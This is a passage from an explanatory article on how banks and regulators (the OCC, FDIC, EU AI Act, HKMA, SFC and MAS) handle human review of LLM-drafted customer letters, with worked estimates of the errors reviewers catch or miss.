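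The OCC suggests that, after an error, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each customer and independently verify that it has finished putting things right. This requires good records. For example, if a model has used the wrong row of the fee table since March, the bank has to find every letter the model has drafted since then, including the ones nobody complained about. A bank without logs may not know which letters the model drafted and would have to compare every letter from that period with the contracts.

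### What an examiner can do about a weak review

If an examiner learns that bank B has never tested its reviewers, she can raise the matter with its managers, but she may not be able to formally criticize the bank.

Supervisors' main formal tool is a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written finding of a problem the bank must correct. New OCC and FDIC standards for MRAs took effect on 2 November 2026, two days before the OCC published its AI framework. According to Crowell & Moring, an MRA now requires an actual violation of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. Departing from the AI framework is not enough by itself, and neither is the possibility of a future violation.

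An untested review would probably not meet either condition. The 180 wrong letters might meet the legal one, because misleading a customer about a fee can break consumer-protection law. But somebody first has to find the letters, and bank B has no process for doing so. If each wrong letter cost the bank $2,000, the total would be $360,000 a month, or about $4.3 million a year, which is unlikely to be a material financial risk for a large bank.

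Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the agencies want examiners to concentrate on material financial risks rather than process and documentation. There is a reasonable case for the new standards, because examiners who criticise missing paperwork tend to get more paperwork, such as a "contract checked" box that a careless reviewer can tick as easily as a careful one. But a bank can now go longer without testing its reviewers before an examiner can insist on it.

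Crowell & Moring cite an October Reuters report that all three federal banking agencies were asking about banks' AI controls. A manager who has to explain to an examiner how she knows that human review works may check beforehand, even if no rule requires her to.

### Europe, Hong Kong and Singapore

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

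The Act therefore requires a competent overseer for these systems, which the OCC's framework cannot do. But neither article requires a bank to measure how many errors its overseers catch. Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for that measurement, since the physicians in the trial described earlier had 20 hours of training on AI and wrong advice still misled them. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. A bank could meet that definition on the day it appoints someone. The EDPS treats whether that person makes a difference as a separate question of effectiveness.

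Most of the drafting tools in banks fall outside Article 14, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals but not writing letters about fees or summarising meetings with clients. A tool that drafts part of a personal loan assessment could count as high-risk, depending on how much it influences the decision. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for uses on this list to 2 December 2027.

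Hong Kong's authorities have asked for human review for certain uses of generative AI. In an August 2024 circular, the HKMA told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of customer-facing applications, to ensure that outputs are accurate and not misleading. That November, the Securities and Futures Commission asked firms that use language models for investment advice or research to have a person check the facts before the output reaches the user.

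Both circulars call for a human reviewer and state the purpose of the review. The HKMA's reference to an early stage suggests that banks may later relax the review. To do that safely, a bank would first need to know how many errors its reviewers had been stopping.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has published one of the few accounts of what a supervisor found inside banks. It reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of AI models in mid-2024 and described the good practices it had seen that December. The banks were using generative AI mostly to assist staff, not to deal directly with customers. This supports the general picture that staff handle a model's output before it reaches customers, but the MAS did not report how many of the model's errors they caught. The guidelines it proposed in November 2025 list human oversight as one of several controls, along with testing and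 monitoring.

### Single outputs or the whole process

Officials disagree about whether reading each output is the right safeguard. The Bank of England and FSB officials mentioned earlier call it inadequate. They want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process as they would have before generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. European Banking Authority staff favour human checks at several points. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk specialist at Citi, ranks human review above every other control against hallucination.

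Sharma's view depends on reviewers catching a large share of the errors, which is more plausible for wrong fees than for omissions. Review might be the most important control in bank A if nothing else stops as many errors. In bank B, review stops only 20 errors a month, so almost any improvement to the model would prevent more.

It makes sense to look at the whole process because its owner can prevent errors as well as catch them. Suppose the person responsible for bank B's mortgage letters has a conventional program look up each fee and insert it in the draft, and the number of wrong drafts falls from 200 to 20. Her reviewers are no better than before and catch only two of the 20, so 18 wrong letters go out. Bank A has much better reviewers but sends out 80 wrong letters, more than four times as many.

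A process owner would also be better placed to notice when staff use a tool for a purpose the bank has not approved. Crowell & Moring quote the OCC's view that activity outside an approved purpose may be a control failure even when the result "appears reasonable". If the letter tool's output starts to include advice on whether customers should repay their mortgages, a reviewer who checks only the figures will still approve the letters.

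But the owner needs to know how many errors remain. If she relies on complaints, the bank will have someone to hold responsible for a failure but may not learn of it any sooner.

The comparison with earlier processes also leaves out a change in the work. An employee who wrote the mortgage letter herself had to look up the fee in the contract, but one who reviews a finished draft can approve it without doing so. A bank that adds an LLM and keeps its old lines of responsibility may therefore lose a check that it never had to document.

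Checking at several points helps most when the checks fail for different reasons. Suppose bank A adds two more checks of the letter, each as good as the first. About 13 of the 200 errors would remain if the three checks missed errors independently, but about 51 would remain if all three missed the same 50 omissions.

The extra checks would be more useful if they took place at different stages and used different documents. One employee could confirm that the fee table is current before the model receives it. A second could compare the draft with the contract, and a third could recheck a sample of sent letters against the full customer file. The bank would have to tell each employee exactly what to verify, or they could repeat the mistake of the two law firms in the California insurance case.

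The best of these to pay for first depends on the number and kind of errors a bank's reviewers now miss. If most are wrong fees, the lookup program is probably the best use of the money. If most are omissions, the program will not help, and reviewers will need fuller documents and more time to read them. Only about one bank in five formally monitors its reviewers, so most would have to choose by judgement.
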